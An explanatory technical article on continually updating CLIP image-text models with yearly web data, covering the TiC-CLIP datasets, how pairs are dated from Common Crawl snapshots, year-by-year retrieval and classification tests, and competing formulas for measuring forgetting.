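# Continual training of CLIP models on time-stamped data, and what it shows about forgetting

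## What CLIP models learn and how updating can harm them

A CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) model is a pair of neural networks that turn images and captions into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a caption that fits it get similar lists. OpenAI researchers introduced the method in 2021, and people use the models to search image collections and to sort pictures into categories that don't have to be fixed in advance. The models are trained on images and captions from the public web, and a model trained only once doesn't reflect later changes to the web. Continual training means updating an existing model as new data arrive. For *TiC-CLIP* (2023; "TiC" stands for "time-continual"), Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues added dates to billions of web image-caption pairs and trained models on them year by year. Most of the evidence on updating CLIP models at web scale starts from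 that work.

### Two encoders and one loss

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the original CLIP model on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. They first trained a network to predict each caption word for word, but this was slow because people describe the same photo in very different ways. They switched to training it to pick the right caption for an image from a batch of candidates, which was about four times more efficient than even a simplified version of word prediction.

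The model does this with two encoders. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector with the same number of dimensions. The model rescales both vectors to length 1, so only their directions matter. Their dot product is then their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Because images and texts share one space, the model can compare any picture with any text.

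Take a batch of $N$ pairs. Write $u_i$ for the vector of image $i$, $v_j$ for the vector of caption $j$, and $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$ for their similarity. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how much small differences in similarity count; the smaller it is, the more they count. Training adjusts the weights of both encoders to lower this loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

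The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$, out of all $N$ captions. The second is the probability that it assigns to the correct image for caption $i$, out of all $N$ images. The loss is called symmetric because it counts both directions equally.

Here is a batch of three, with similarities invented to keep the arithmetic short:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bicycle" | "a nurse in a surgical mask" |
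|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Photo of the bicycle | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Photo of the nurse | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Let $\tau = 0.1$, so that dividing by $\tau$ turns 0.3 into 3. For the dog photo, the denominator is $e^3 + e^1 + e^0 = 23.80$, and the correct caption gets a probability of $20.09 / 23.80 = 0.844$. The bicycle photo also gives 0.844. For the nurse photo, the denominator is $e^0 + e^2 + e^1 = 11.11$, and the correct caption gets only $2.72 / 11.11 = 0.245$, because the bicycle caption scores higher. The negative logarithms of these probabilities are 0.170, 0.170 and 1.408, with a mean of 0.582.

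The columns give the probabilities for matching each caption to a photo. The correct photo gets probability 0.844 for the dog caption, 0.665 for the bicycle caption and 0.576 for the nurse caption, and the mean negative logarithm is 0.376. Averaging this with the mean for the rows gives a loss of 0.479, compared with $\log 3$, or 1.099, for random guessing. About two thirds of the loss comes from the nurse pair, so a training step mostly pulls that photo and its caption together and pushes the photo away from the bicycle caption. If the similarity of the nurse pair rose from 0.1 to 0.3 and nothing else changed, the loss would fall to 0.227.

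Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch contained more than a billion wrong pairings. They also had the model learn the temperature during training, starting from 0.07.

This formula covers only the pairs in the current batch, but each training step changes weights that the model uses for every image and caption. A step on new pairs can therefore push an old photo away from its old caption, and the loss for that step will not include this damage.

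### Zero-shot classification and retrieval

Zero-shot use means using the model on a task without giving it any training examples from that task. To classify a photo, the user puts each class name into a short sentence such as "a photo of a dog", runs the sentences through the text encoder, and picks the class whose vector is most similar to the photo's. Radford and colleagues used this method to classify 76.2% of photos correctly on ImageNet, a standard set of photos in 1,000 classes. That matched the original ResNet-50, a network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photos that CLIP did not use. Using the sentence template instead of the bare class name raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging 80 different templates added another 3.5. One problem with bare names is that some are ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine called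 "crane".

Retrieval uses the same similarities to rank a set of captions for a given photo, or a set of photos for a given caption. The usual score is Recall@1, the share of queries whose correct match ranks first. In the batch above, the correct caption ranks first for two of the three photos, so image-to-text Recall@1 is 67%. Text-to-image Recall@1 is 100% because the correct photo ranks first for every caption, even the nurse caption, whose similarity to its photo is only 0.1.

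Both uses depend entirely on where the two encoders place their vectors, so one bad update can lower scores on many tasks at once. There is no task-specific part that someone could repair separately.

### Going out of date, forgetting and loss of plasticity

A model that isn't updated goes out of date as the world changes, though its scores on old tests stay the same. Garg and colleagues compared OpenAI's CLIP models, trained on data up to 2020, with more recently trained models from the open-source OpenCLIP project. The OpenAI models were about 8% less accurate at retrieval on web data from 2021–2022, and the gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19.

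A newer benchmark, built for another purpose, gives a hint of the same thing. For *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected images for 560 concepts in seven categories, one of which covers concepts affected by the passage of time. They then used a 2021 OpenAI CLIP model to pick out a hard subset of images that it matched poorly with their own concepts. Time-affected concepts supplied 3,972 of the 14,285 hard images, more than any other category. The counts imply that at least two thirds of the time-affected images ended up in the hard subset, compared with fewer than half of all images. Some of this may be noise, since the images came from web searches and image generators. Newer models were also not always better at recognizing the hard images. Across the 37 models tested, average recognition on the hard subset fell from 48.4% for models released in 2022 to 41.1% for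 those released in 2023, and reached 52.4% for those released in 2025. Models also differ in size and training data, so release year is a crude guide to what a model has learned.

Forgetting is the loss, caused by an update, of an ability that the model had or would have had if it had been retrained on all the data. An updated model can therefore do better on old photos than its predecessor and still have forgotten something, if full retraining would have improved it more. *Continual Learning for VLMs* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2025), a survey of vision-language models, describes two forms of forgetting that apply to CLIP. In one, image vectors and caption vectors for old concepts drift apart, which can ruin retrieval while image classification accuracy stays high. In the other, training on a narrow subject such as flowers distorts the shared vector space until unrelated concepts, such as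 cars and airplanes, become hard to tell apart. Most of the research the survey covers is on fine-tuning a finished model on a series of small tasks. Far less is on continuing the original training with new web data, and results from one setting may not carry over to the other.

Loss of plasticity means that a network that has already had a lot of training learns new data less well than a fresh network would. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* by training one network on 2,000 tasks in a row, each to tell two ImageNet classes apart. They tested it only on the task it had just trained on, so forgetting earlier tasks could not affect the score. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the level of a linear model.

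Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found a related effect in a setting closer to a yearly update. They trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and then continued training it on the whole set. It reached 74.4% accuracy on held-out photos, compared with 78.0% for the same network trained on the whole set from random weights. Forgetting cannot explain the difference, because the second round of training included all the data from the first.

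It is less clear whether CLIP models suffer from this. Garg and colleagues looked for the effect in their CLIP runs and did not find it. They also trained a classifier on ImageNet in eight stages, each adding to the earlier data, and got 80.0%, against 80.9% for a single run on everything. One explanation they offer is that CLIP training usually stops well before the network overfits its data. That is plausible but probably incomplete, since Ash and Adams saw damage after only a few passes over the first half of the data. Garg and colleagues also randomly altered the training images and penalised large weights, two standard defences against overfitting that Ash and Adams did not use in their main experiments. In addition, the longest CLIP sequence in *TiC-CLIP* has seven time steps, each a batch of newly arrived data, usually a year's worth, whereas Dohare and colleagues needed hundreds of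 tasks to see the full decline.

These problems are easy to confuse because they all lower the score. A weak result on this year's photos could come from a model that nobody has updated, an updated model that has lost plasticity, or too little training. Telling these apart requires a comparison with a model trained from random weights on all the data.

### Warm start and replay

A warm start means beginning an update from the previous model's weights instead of random ones. Its appeal is that it takes less compute than training from scratch. Garg and colleagues cite one large CLIP model that took 240,000 GPU-hours to train, roughly a month on 400 GPUs, and few organisations can repeat that every time new data come in. With a warm start, the model starts with its old abilities, but nothing about the method protects them during training.

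Replay protects against forgetting by mixing data from earlier time steps into the training data of the update. Because old pairs return to the batches, a step that separates an old photo from its caption raises the loss again, and training corrects it. Old captions also serve again as wrong answers for new photos, which helps keep old and new concepts apart.

If the computing budget is fixed, every old pair that replay adds to a batch takes the place of a new one. Replay also requires storing the old data, which deletion rules may not allow.

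### Why yearly web data differs from the classic tests

Much of what researchers believe about forgetting comes from tests that remove all or nearly all of the old training data. In *Memory-Efficient Continual Learning with CLIP Models*, King, Mortazavi and colleagues (2026) split ImageNet into ten tasks of 100 classes each and trained a CLIP model on one task after another. When the second task begins, the only data left from the first 100 classes are the examples kept in a small replay memory. The memory has a fixed size, so it holds fewer examples per class as classes are added.

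In *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?*, Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues (2021) argue that tests of this kind make forgetting look worse than it would be in many applications, because real data streams repeat themselves. In *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition*, Hemati, Cossu and colleagues (2023) distinguish repetition, which is a property of the stream, from replay, which the trainer chooses to do.

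Web crawls often return to the same addresses, but something on the page has usually changed. Common Crawl, whose web snapshots are the source of the largest time-stamped CLIP dataset, captured 3.1 billion pages in April 2021, and only 1.35 billion of them were at addresses it had never visited before. By Common Crawl's measure, the share of pages that are exactly identical from one crawl to another is tiny, about the size of the measurement error.

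Garg and colleagues kept only the earliest appearance of each image-caption pair in their CLIP training data, so their later years contain few exact repeats. Neighbouring years still share subject matter, because people post new photos of dogs and bicycles every year, and training on the new photos rehearses the old concepts. In a dataset of Flickr photos, they found that the images and the nouns in the captions drifted gradually away from those of the first period, without the sudden breaks of the ten-task test.

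Two studies of language models give some idea of how well natural repetition can substitute for replay. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six open language models on web pages collected after each model's original data ended. Only 30–40% of the URLs in those crawls were new. Five of the six models got better at questions about events from before the update, which Öncel and colleagues attribute mainly to the re-crawled pages. These average gains included some losses, however. On true-or-false questions about the earlier period, OLMo2-7B, the model that gained most, changed 26.0% of its answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong.

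*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) found worse forgetting over a longer period. It updated language models month by month on web crawls from 2013 to 2024. Models that trained only on each new month forgot the older crawls badly within a few years, and replay was essential to prevent this. The monthly data included repeated pages by default, but that repetition was not enough to prevent forgetting. The two studies most likely differ because of the time span, since the other study made a single update and *TiC-LM* made 113. This suggests that a CLIP model could show little forgetting after one yearly update and still forget older data over several.

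When a new year of image-caption pairs arrives, leaving the old model unchanged requires no training, but the model falls further behind. Training a replacement from random weights on all the data gives the safest result, but takes more compute as the data accumulate. Continuing to train from the old weights takes less compute. Developers can do this on the new data alone or mix in some of the old data, in which case they must choose how much to include and which parts. Comparing these options means testing each model on data from different years, which requires knowing when each pair appeared on the web.

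## Dating image-text data and splitting it into time steps

Garg and colleagues built three datasets in which every image-caption pair has a date. For the two smaller ones, TiC-YFCC and TiC-RedCaps, they took the dates from the websites where people posted the pictures. The largest, TiC-DataComp, is built from a collection without dates, so they worked out when each of its 12.7 billion pairs first appeared on the web.

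### Recovering dates from old web snapshots

The undated collection is CommonPool, which Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) built in *DataComp* to compare ways of choosing CLIP training data. They extracted each image's address and alt-text, the short description that web authors attach to an image, from Common Crawl's roughly monthly metadata files from 2014 to November 2022. This gave 88 billion distinct pairs of address and alt-text, which they shuffled. They tried to download about 40 billion of the images and got only 16.8 billion, partly because many links were dead. Removing offensive content and near-copies of common test images left 13.1 billion pairs, from which they drew 12.8 billion at random.

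The released collection doesn't record which snapshots a pair came from, so Garg and colleagues went through the Common Crawl files again and tagged each pair with its snapshot. They then matched the tagged pairs against CommonPool, losing about 0.1 billion whose images had gone offline. If a pair occurred in several snapshots, they kept only the earliest. This gives each pair a date accurate to the month of the snapshot.

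A pair is one image address together with one caption, and its date is when Common Crawl first found that combination. If a shop puts a photo of a bicycle online in May 2015 and Common Crawl first visits the page in March 2016, the pair is dated March 2016, ten months late. If the shop rewrites the caption in 2020, the old photo and the new caption form a new pair, dated 2020 or later. Copying the photo to another site also creates a new pair with its own date.

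The date therefore marks when Common Crawl first found the pair, which can be long after someone took or posted the picture. Gadre and colleagues warn that the snapshots may include addresses from the early days of the internet, which are dated 2014 at the earliest. This may be why 2014 has more pairs than 2015 (245 million versus 176 million).

An image can also be newer than its assigned date. Gadre and colleagues downloaded the images between December 2022 and March 2023, so if a site had replaced the image at an address since the first crawl, the dataset pairs the old caption with the new image. The dataset also includes a pair from 2014 only if its image was still online eight years later, so large, stable sites are probably overrepresented in the early years.

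Garg and colleagues checked the crawl dates of 10,000 pairs with images from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that provides each photo's true upload time on request. Pairs with later upload dates tended to have later crawl dates, and the researchers concluded that the crawl date is, on average, a reasonably accurate stand-in for the upload date. They plotted the comparison but gave no correlation coefficient or typical error in months, so it's hard to say how many pairs end up in the wrong year. They also checked only one site, and Common Crawl may take longer to find smaller sites.

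When image-text pairs are dated later than they were made, forgetting probably looks a little milder than it is. Some old content ends up in later years' data, so a model trained only on the new data gets some accidental rehearsal.

### Flickr and Reddit data

TiC-YFCC comes from YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million photos and videos that people uploaded to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. Garg and colleagues used a subset of 15 million photos that OpenAI had selected for their natural-language captions. YFCC100M records when people took their photos and when they uploaded them. Garg and colleagues used the upload date, which suits the purpose because a model can only learn from a photo once it is online.

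TiC-RedCaps comes from RedCaps, a set of 12 million images and captions from hand-picked Reddit forums, and its dates are when people created the posts. TiC-RedCaps and TiC-YFCC are far smaller than TiC-DataComp, but their dates don't depend on when a crawler visited a page. If a result holds on all three, errors in the crawl dates are unlikely to explain it.

| Dataset | Source | What the date records | Pairs | Years | Time steps |
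|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TiC-DataComp | Common Crawl | First crawl | 12.7 billion | 2014–2022 | 7 |
| TiC-YFCC | Flickr | Upload | 14.7 million | Up to 2014 | 4 |
| TiC-RedCaps | Reddit | Creation of the post | 11.5 million | 2011–2020 | 4 |

Garg and colleagues describe the time steps of TiC-YFCC inconsistently. In the main text, they say the data starts in 2008 and label the steps 2011 to 2014. In the appendix, they list pair counts for 2004–2008 (4.3 million), 2009–2010 (4.1 million), 2011–2012 (4.0 million) and 2012–2014 (2.3 million). A step in TiC-YFCC may therefore cover two years or more. The steps of TiC-RedCaps run from 2017 to 2020 and contain 4.2, 1.7, 2.5 and 3.1 million pairs.

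### Seven steps of unequal size

TiC-DataComp comes in three sizes, with pools of about 128 million, 1.28 billion and 12.8 billion pairs before filtering. Each smaller pool is a random subset of the larger one, so all three should have roughly the same mix of years. These are the counts for the largest, before and after a basic filter that drops non-English captions, very short captions and small images:

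| Time step | All pairs (millions) | After basic filtering (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | 1,086 | 237 |
| 2017 | 1,906 | 400 |
| 2018 | 1,878 | 501 |
| 2019 | 2,016 | 520 |
| 2020 | 1,779 | 417 |
| 2021 | 2,044 | 494 |
| 2022 | 1,442 | 372 |

The unfiltered counts add up to 12.15 billion pairs, about half a billion fewer than the total Garg and colleagues give. Pairs with later dates may account for part of the difference, since the download commands in their public code run to 2023.

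The first step pools three years because the early years hold so little data. After filtering, 2015 has only 51 million pairs, a tenth as many as 2019, yet every step gets the same amount of training. At the largest size, the whole sequence processes about 12.9 billion pairs, counting repeats. Split over nine separate years, that is 1.4 billion per year, so a model training on the 2015 data alone would go through it about 28 times. With the early years pooled, the model goes through the first step's data about eight times and the 2019 data between three and four times. The smaller datasets have the same problem, and Garg and colleagues pooled their early years too.

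### The rules of the stream

The experiments simulate an organisation that receives a large batch of new data and needs a usable model soon afterwards. At each time step, the learner trains on one new batch and delivers a model, without seeing data from later years. The dates are precise enough for monthly batches, but Garg and colleagues used yearly ones and left monthly updates to future work.

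Every method may start from the last checkpoint, the saved weights of the model from the previous step. A checkpoint takes up very little storage. The ones Apple published from Garg and colleagues' work are 1.8 GB each.

Storing old data takes a lot of space, and deletion rules may forbid keeping it, so Garg and colleagues tested methods that replay all the old data, a limited amount of it or none. They note that storage is much cheaper than computing at this scale, so deletion rules are probably the more common reason for not keeping old data. Some web data also disappears without any such rule. Gadre and colleagues distribute CommonPool as a list of image addresses, and people who download it later get fewer images. They also publish a fingerprint of each image, so downloaders can check whether the picture at an address has changed.

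Garg and colleagues measured compute in multiply-accumulate operations (one multiplication and one addition each). They fixed a total for each dataset and divided it equally between the time steps. Only full retraining and a few variants marked as exceptions got more. The batches still differed in size, so a model training only on the 2022 data trains on each pair about 40% more often than a model training only on the larger 2019 batch. Scores from different years therefore reflect how often the model trained on each pair as well as the content of that year's data. Comparisons between methods at the same step are safer, because each method has the same new data and, apart from the exceptions, the same compute.

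### Measuring how the data drift

A sequence of yearly batches is a useful test only if the years differ. To compare the images, Garg and colleagues ran pictures from each time step through an OpenAI CLIP image encoder. They then compared the resulting sets of vectors using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which summarises each set by its mean vector $\mu$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a table of how the vectors spread around the mean. The distance between the first step and step $t$ is

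$$\mathrm{FID}(1,t)=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_t\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_t-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term grows when the average picture changes, and the second grows when the variety of pictures changes.

For the captions, they used a language model to find the five nouns that best fit each caption, taken from WordNet, a large dictionary that groups words by meaning. This gives each time step a distribution $P_t$ over nouns, where $P_t(w)$ is the share of noun $w$. They compared these distributions using the total variation distance:

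$$\mathrm{TV}(1,t)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{w}\lvert P_1(w)-P_t(w)\rvert$$

The distance between two time steps is 0 if every noun has the same share in both and 1 if they have no nouns in common. For example, if "dog" falls from 50% to 40% of all nouns, "mask" rises from 20% to 30% and the other shares stay the same, the distance is 0.1.

Both distances grew with time in the medium-sized TiC-DataComp, as they did in the Flickr photos. The web images also visibly changed, with masks shifting from masquerade to surgical, image quality improving, and more objects appearing in everyday settings instead of centred on a white background.

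These measurements show that the data change, but not why, or how much the change hurts a model's performance. The mix of pictures could shift because the world changed, because Common Crawl visited different sites, or because older images survive only on some sites. The FID curve may also understate how much is new, because the encoder that produced the vectors was trained on no data from after 2020 and may place an unfamiliar object close to a familiar one. Measuring the effect on performance requires tests built from each year's data.

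### Earlier benchmarks: CLEAR and CLOC

Two benchmarks from 2021 had already ordered Flickr photos by time. In the first, *The CLEAR Benchmark*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2021) sorted 7.8 million YFCC100M photos from 2004 to 2014 by upload date and split them into 11 periods of about 700,000 each. They chose ten subjects whose appearance changes, such as computers, cameras and cosplay. For each subject, they used CLIP to pick the best-matching 0.1% of the photos in each period and paid people to check the results, since CLIP was wrong about 20% of the time. The labelled part covers ten of the periods and has 300 photos per period for each subject and for an eleventh class of background images, or 33,000 photos in all.

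CLEAR's main contribution to later work is its test method. Lin and colleagues tested each model on photos from the period after its training data, because a deployed model always receives data newer than what it was trained on. They found that the usual practice of testing on photos from the same period as the training data makes models look better than they are.

CLOC is larger, with 39 million photos from 2006 to 2014. Its task is to predict a photo's location, which needs no manual labelling because many Flickr photos already include one. The photos arrive in sequence in small batches, and each batch serves first as a test and then as training data.

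Neither benchmark is suitable for continuing a CLIP model's original training. Both are designed for training classifiers on fixed sets of labels, whereas CLIP learns from free-form captions, and their data ends in 2014. CLEAR also has too few labelled photos, and these may be easier for CLIP than ordinary photos because CLIP helped to choose them. Researchers still use both benchmarks for image classification, for example in *DuoCL* (2026), which tests a method for learning from a continuous stream of images.

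### What is public, and the gap after 2022

Apple distributes TiC-DataComp as lists of identifiers for CommonPool's image-text pairs, grouped by month and by year, with separate lists for the test sets. Researchers need their own copy of CommonPool's images, which Garg and colleagues' code then sorts into time steps. The code builds on the public DataComp and OpenCLIP code and includes scripts for splitting the Flickr and Reddit data.

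Apple has also published three series of trained models, each with one checkpoint per time step from 2016 onwards. The models in *TiC-CLIP-basic-sequential* were trained on each year's new data alone, while those in *TiC-CLIP-basic-cumulative* and *TiC-CLIP-bestpool-cumulative* also replayed old data. The bestpool series used a stricter data filter based on CLIP scores. Researchers can start from any of these checkpoints and train on the next year's data without repeating the earlier training.

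The data stop in 2022, however, and as of December 2026 no public dataset of dated image-caption pairs seems to go further. Gadre and colleagues said in 2023 that they had no plans to update CommonPool. The makers of other large collections, including LAION-5B, did not prioritize dates, according to *Temporal Image Caption Retrieval Competition* (2024). Li and colleagues' dated web data run to July 2024 but contain only text.

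Continuing training from the 2022 checkpoints requires collecting and dating newer image-text pairs. The obstacle is mostly the work involved, because Common Crawl still publishes snapshots and the same matching procedure should work on them. Until someone does this, the yearly experiments on CLIP models cover only the web from before AI-generated images became common.

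## Testing a model year by year and measuring forgetting

Every pair in Garg and colleagues' datasets has a date, so they could set aside test data from each time step and score every model on all of it. They call these tests dynamic tasks, as opposed to static tasks, which are fixed test sets such as ImageNet. Measuring forgetting from the dynamic scores is harder, because the usual summary figures also depend on how difficult each year's test is and how well the model learned the newest data.

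### Yearly retrieval tests

The main dynamic task is retrieval, in which the model has to pick each photo's caption out of all the captions in a test set, and each caption's photo out of all the photos. Garg and colleagues held out a sample of pairs from each time step, ranging from 23,085 pairs for the first step of TiC-DataComp to 53,058 for 2019. Recall@1 falls as the number of candidates grows, so they tested on equally large samples from each set: 4,000 pairs for TiC-DataComp and 1,000 for TiC-YFCC and TiC-RedCaps. With 4,000 candidates, random guessing would succeed 0.025% of the time. Because the sample sizes differ, scores on TiC-DataComp are not directly comparable with scores on the other two datasets.

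They repeated the draw with three random seeds and combined the results. A score near 60% on 4,000 queries has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, which three draws reduce to about 0.45. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error is about 1.5 points for one draw and 0.9 for three. The result tables in *TiC-CLIP* give no error ranges, so differences of less than a point between two methods mean little. A second training run could also give a slightly different model. Li and colleagues trained one of their language models three times to estimate that variation.

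Garg and colleagues also built two retrieval sets. One contains only pairs whose captions mention "covid", which limits it to data from after 2019. The other contains only pairs with images from Flickr. Comparing a model's results on the two shows whether it struggles with recent data in general or with particular new subjects.

All test pairs were removed from the training data. Apple's yearly training lists exclude these pairs, but its monthly lists still include them, so anyone training on monthly data has to remove them first. Copies of a test photo with a different web address or caption may remain in the training data. This probably matters little for comparing methods. When Li and colleagues removed duplicates from their own test sets, models' scores relative to a fully retrained model stayed closely correlated with the original ones.

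The size of the test set also matters when repeating the experiments. Garg and colleagues warn in their released code that final tests should be run on the largest version of the data. The medium pool contains about 1% of all pairs, so it should include only about 500 of the 49,841 test pairs from 2021. Finding the right caption among 500 is much easier than among 4,000.

### A yearly classification test

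The second dynamic task, TiC-DataComp-Net, measures how well a model sorts each year's photos into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Garg and colleagues took the labels from the captions, since nobody had labelled the photos by hand. They kept a pair only if its caption contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, and they dropped very small images and very short captions. Then they compared each caption with the definition of its class, using a language model that turns sentences into vectors, and kept the pair only if the similarity was above 0.5. For example, a caption about a Jaguar parked outside a hotel contains the name of an animal class but doesn't fit the animal's definition well, so the last step should remove it.

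They modelled the procedure on LAIONNet, an earlier dataset by Shirali and Hardt, but deliberately left out its use of CLIP scores to check that each image matched its text. A CLIP model trained on data up to 2020 may give low scores to photos of things that have changed since then, so filtering by those scores would remove the photos most important to the test.

The disadvantage is that the images themselves aren't checked. A caption can name a sports car when the photo shows only its keys, so some labels are wrong and even a perfect model would score below 100%. These errors should affect all models about equally, so they distort comparisons between models less than they distort the scores themselves.

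The classes are also limited to ImageNet's, so the test can show that phones or masks look different now, but it cannot include subjects outside those classes. On the large TiC-DataComp, fully retrained models averaged 40.0% in classification on photos from their latest training year and 35.2% on photos from later years. For retrieval, the averages were 58.6% and 41.8%. Classification scores change much less from year to year, so they are a weaker test of whether a model is up to date. Garg and colleagues also report separate scores for groups of classes that change faster, such as motor vehicles.

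### The 28 static tasks

The static tasks are 27 classification tests and one retrieval test, Flickr30k, all used zero-shot. They include ImageNet and six variants of it, such as sketches of the same classes and photos of objects in unusual positions. Others cover food, flowers, traffic signs, handwritten digits, satellite images and tissue samples. Most of the tests come from the DataComp benchmark.

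Garg and colleagues report an average over all 28 tests, but the tests are very different. Random guessing gets 50% on a tissue test with two classes and 0.25% on a scene test with 397 classes. All tests count equally, although one has 711 images and another has 108,754. The way the average is calculated may also have changed between experiments. For what appears to be the same run on the medium TiC-DataComp, the average is 30.0 in the main results and 17.9 in an appendix, although the ImageNet and Flickr30k scores are identical. It is therefore safer to compare these averages only within one table, or to use the ImageNet score.

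### The performance matrix

If the data have $T$ time steps, each training method produces $T$ models. Testing each of them on the data from every step gives a $T \times T$ matrix $E$, where $E_{i,j}$ is the score of the model trained up to step $i$ on test data from step $j$. Each row contains one model's scores on every year, and each column contains every model's scores on one year. Garg and colleagues summarise the matrix in three averages:

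$$\text{in-domain}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i}E_{i,i}\qquad \text{backward}=\frac{2}{T(T-1)}\sum_{j<i}E_{i,j}\qquad \text{forward}=\frac{2}{T(T-1)}\sum_{j>i}E_{i,j}$$

In-domain performance is the average score on the latest year in each model's training data. Backward transfer is the average score on years before that one, and forward transfer is the average score on years after it. The formula in the paper's appendix also includes the latest-year scores in backward transfer, but the paper's reported scores match the definition here.

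This invented example is for sequential training, which means starting from the previous model and training on the new data alone:

| Model trained up to | Tested on year 1 | Tested on year 2 | Tested on year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60 | 50 | 45 |
| Year 2 | 55 | 64 | 52 |
| Year 3 | 50 | 58 | 66 |

In-domain performance is the mean of 60, 64 and 66, which is 63.3. Backward transfer is the mean of 55, 50 and 58, which is 54.3. Forward transfer is the mean of 50, 45 and 52, which is 49.0. Forgetting is most directly visible in the first column, where the score on year 1 falls from 60 to 55 to 50.

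### Why plain backward transfer misleads

Garg and colleagues took these averages from Lin and colleagues, who had simplified an older definition. The older one subtracted a model score from each entry before averaging, and Lin and colleagues dropped the subtraction so that backward transfer would mirror forward transfer. In an appendix, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the result. The matrix for full retraining on TiC-YFCC shows how:

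| Model trained up to | Step 1 test | Step 2 test | Step 3 test | Step 4 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 18.6 | 16.9 |
| Step 2 | 56.4 | 59.2 | 34.2 | 28.9 |
| Step 3 | 62.1 | 65.5 | 71.4 | 41.1 |
| Step 4 | 67.1 | 69.6 | 75.6 | 78.0 |

Average backward transfer (66.1) is higher than average in-domain performance (61.8), even though every model scores lower on old data than on its own latest data, because the two averages weight the models differently. Each of the four models contributes one in-domain score, including the weak first model's 38.7. The first model has no earlier data to be tested on, so it contributes no backward scores, while the strong last model contributes three of the six.

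The revised version compares each model with itself. Relative backward transfer subtracts a model's in-domain score from each of its scores on earlier years:

$$\text{relative backward}=\frac{2}{T(T-1)}\sum_{j<i}\left(E_{i,j}-E_{i,i}\right)$$

This is the same as subtracting from backward transfer an in-domain average that weights each model as backward transfer does. For full retraining on TiC-YFCC, that average is 72.7, so the relative score is 66.1 − 72.7 = −6.6. In the invented example, the differences are −9, −16 and −8, with a mean of −11.

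Forward transfer has the opposite bias, because early models are tested on more later years than late models are. For full retraining on the large TiC-DataComp, plain forward transfer is 16.8 points below in-domain performance, but relative forward transfer is only −13.3.

### What the relative score still mixes up

Some years' tests are easier than others. The last row of the TiC-YFCC matrix is for a model trained on all four steps' data together, which scored 67.1 on the first step and 78.0 on the last. The difference cannot come from forgetting, because the model did not learn the steps in sequence. It may come from vaguer captions on the older photos or from better coverage of later data in training. Either way, it lowers the relative score.

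The relative score also gets worse when a model learns the new year better. If the last model in the invented example scored 70 on year 3 instead of 66 and nothing else changed, relative backward transfer would fall from −11 to −13.7, although the model would do at least as well on every year. On TiC-YFCC, averaging the weights of old and new models gave better results than plain sequential training both in-domain (53.4 against 48.4) and on earlier data (44.7 against 42.2), but a worse relative score (−15.6 against −9.5).

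### Other formulas for forgetting

Researchers use several other formulas, often under the same names, and most compare scores within a column. Garg and colleagues credit their relative version, which subtracts the later model's in-domain score, $E_{i,i}$, to Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018). But Lin and colleagues describe that formula as subtracting $E_{j,j}$, the score of the model that had just been trained on year $j$, and the image-memorability study *Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images* (2024) gives the same version.

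*No Forgetting Learning* (2025) gives an older formula by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato that looks only at the final model. It averages the change from each year's original score to its final score, $E_{T,j}-E_{j,j}$, over all years but the last. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports the same quantity with the sign reversed, along with a version that uses the best earlier score on each year in place of the original one. On the invented matrix, the formulas give these results:

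| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative backward transfer in *TiC-CLIP* | Each model's scores on earlier years with its own in-domain score | −11 |
| Backward transfer in *Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images* | Every later score on a year with its original score | −7 |
| Backward transfer in *No Forgetting Learning* | Only the final score on a year with its original score | −8 |
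| Average forgetting in *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* | The best earlier score on a year with its final score | 8 |
| Forgetting in *Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images* | The original and final scores on the first year only | 10 |

The drop of 8 is the mean of the 10 points lost on year 1 (from 60 to 50) and the 6 lost on year 2 (from 64 to 58). Comparing scores within a column removes the problem of easy and hard years, because both scores come from the same test. But Li and colleagues point out that if the original score is poor, later scores look misleadingly good next to it.

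Comparing a CLIP model's final score on an old test with its first score can easily hide forgetting, because CLIP models start weak and keep improving. On the large TiC-DataComp, a model trained sequentially scored 47.1 on the 2016 test after the first step, 52.6 after the second and 49.4 after the last. Its final score was 2.3 points above its first but 3.2 points below its best earlier score. A fully retrained model scored 66.9 on the same test, 17.5 points above the sequential model's final score. Li and colleagues found that their language models' scores on Wikipedia text from a given month also often peaked years after the models had trained on that month's web data.

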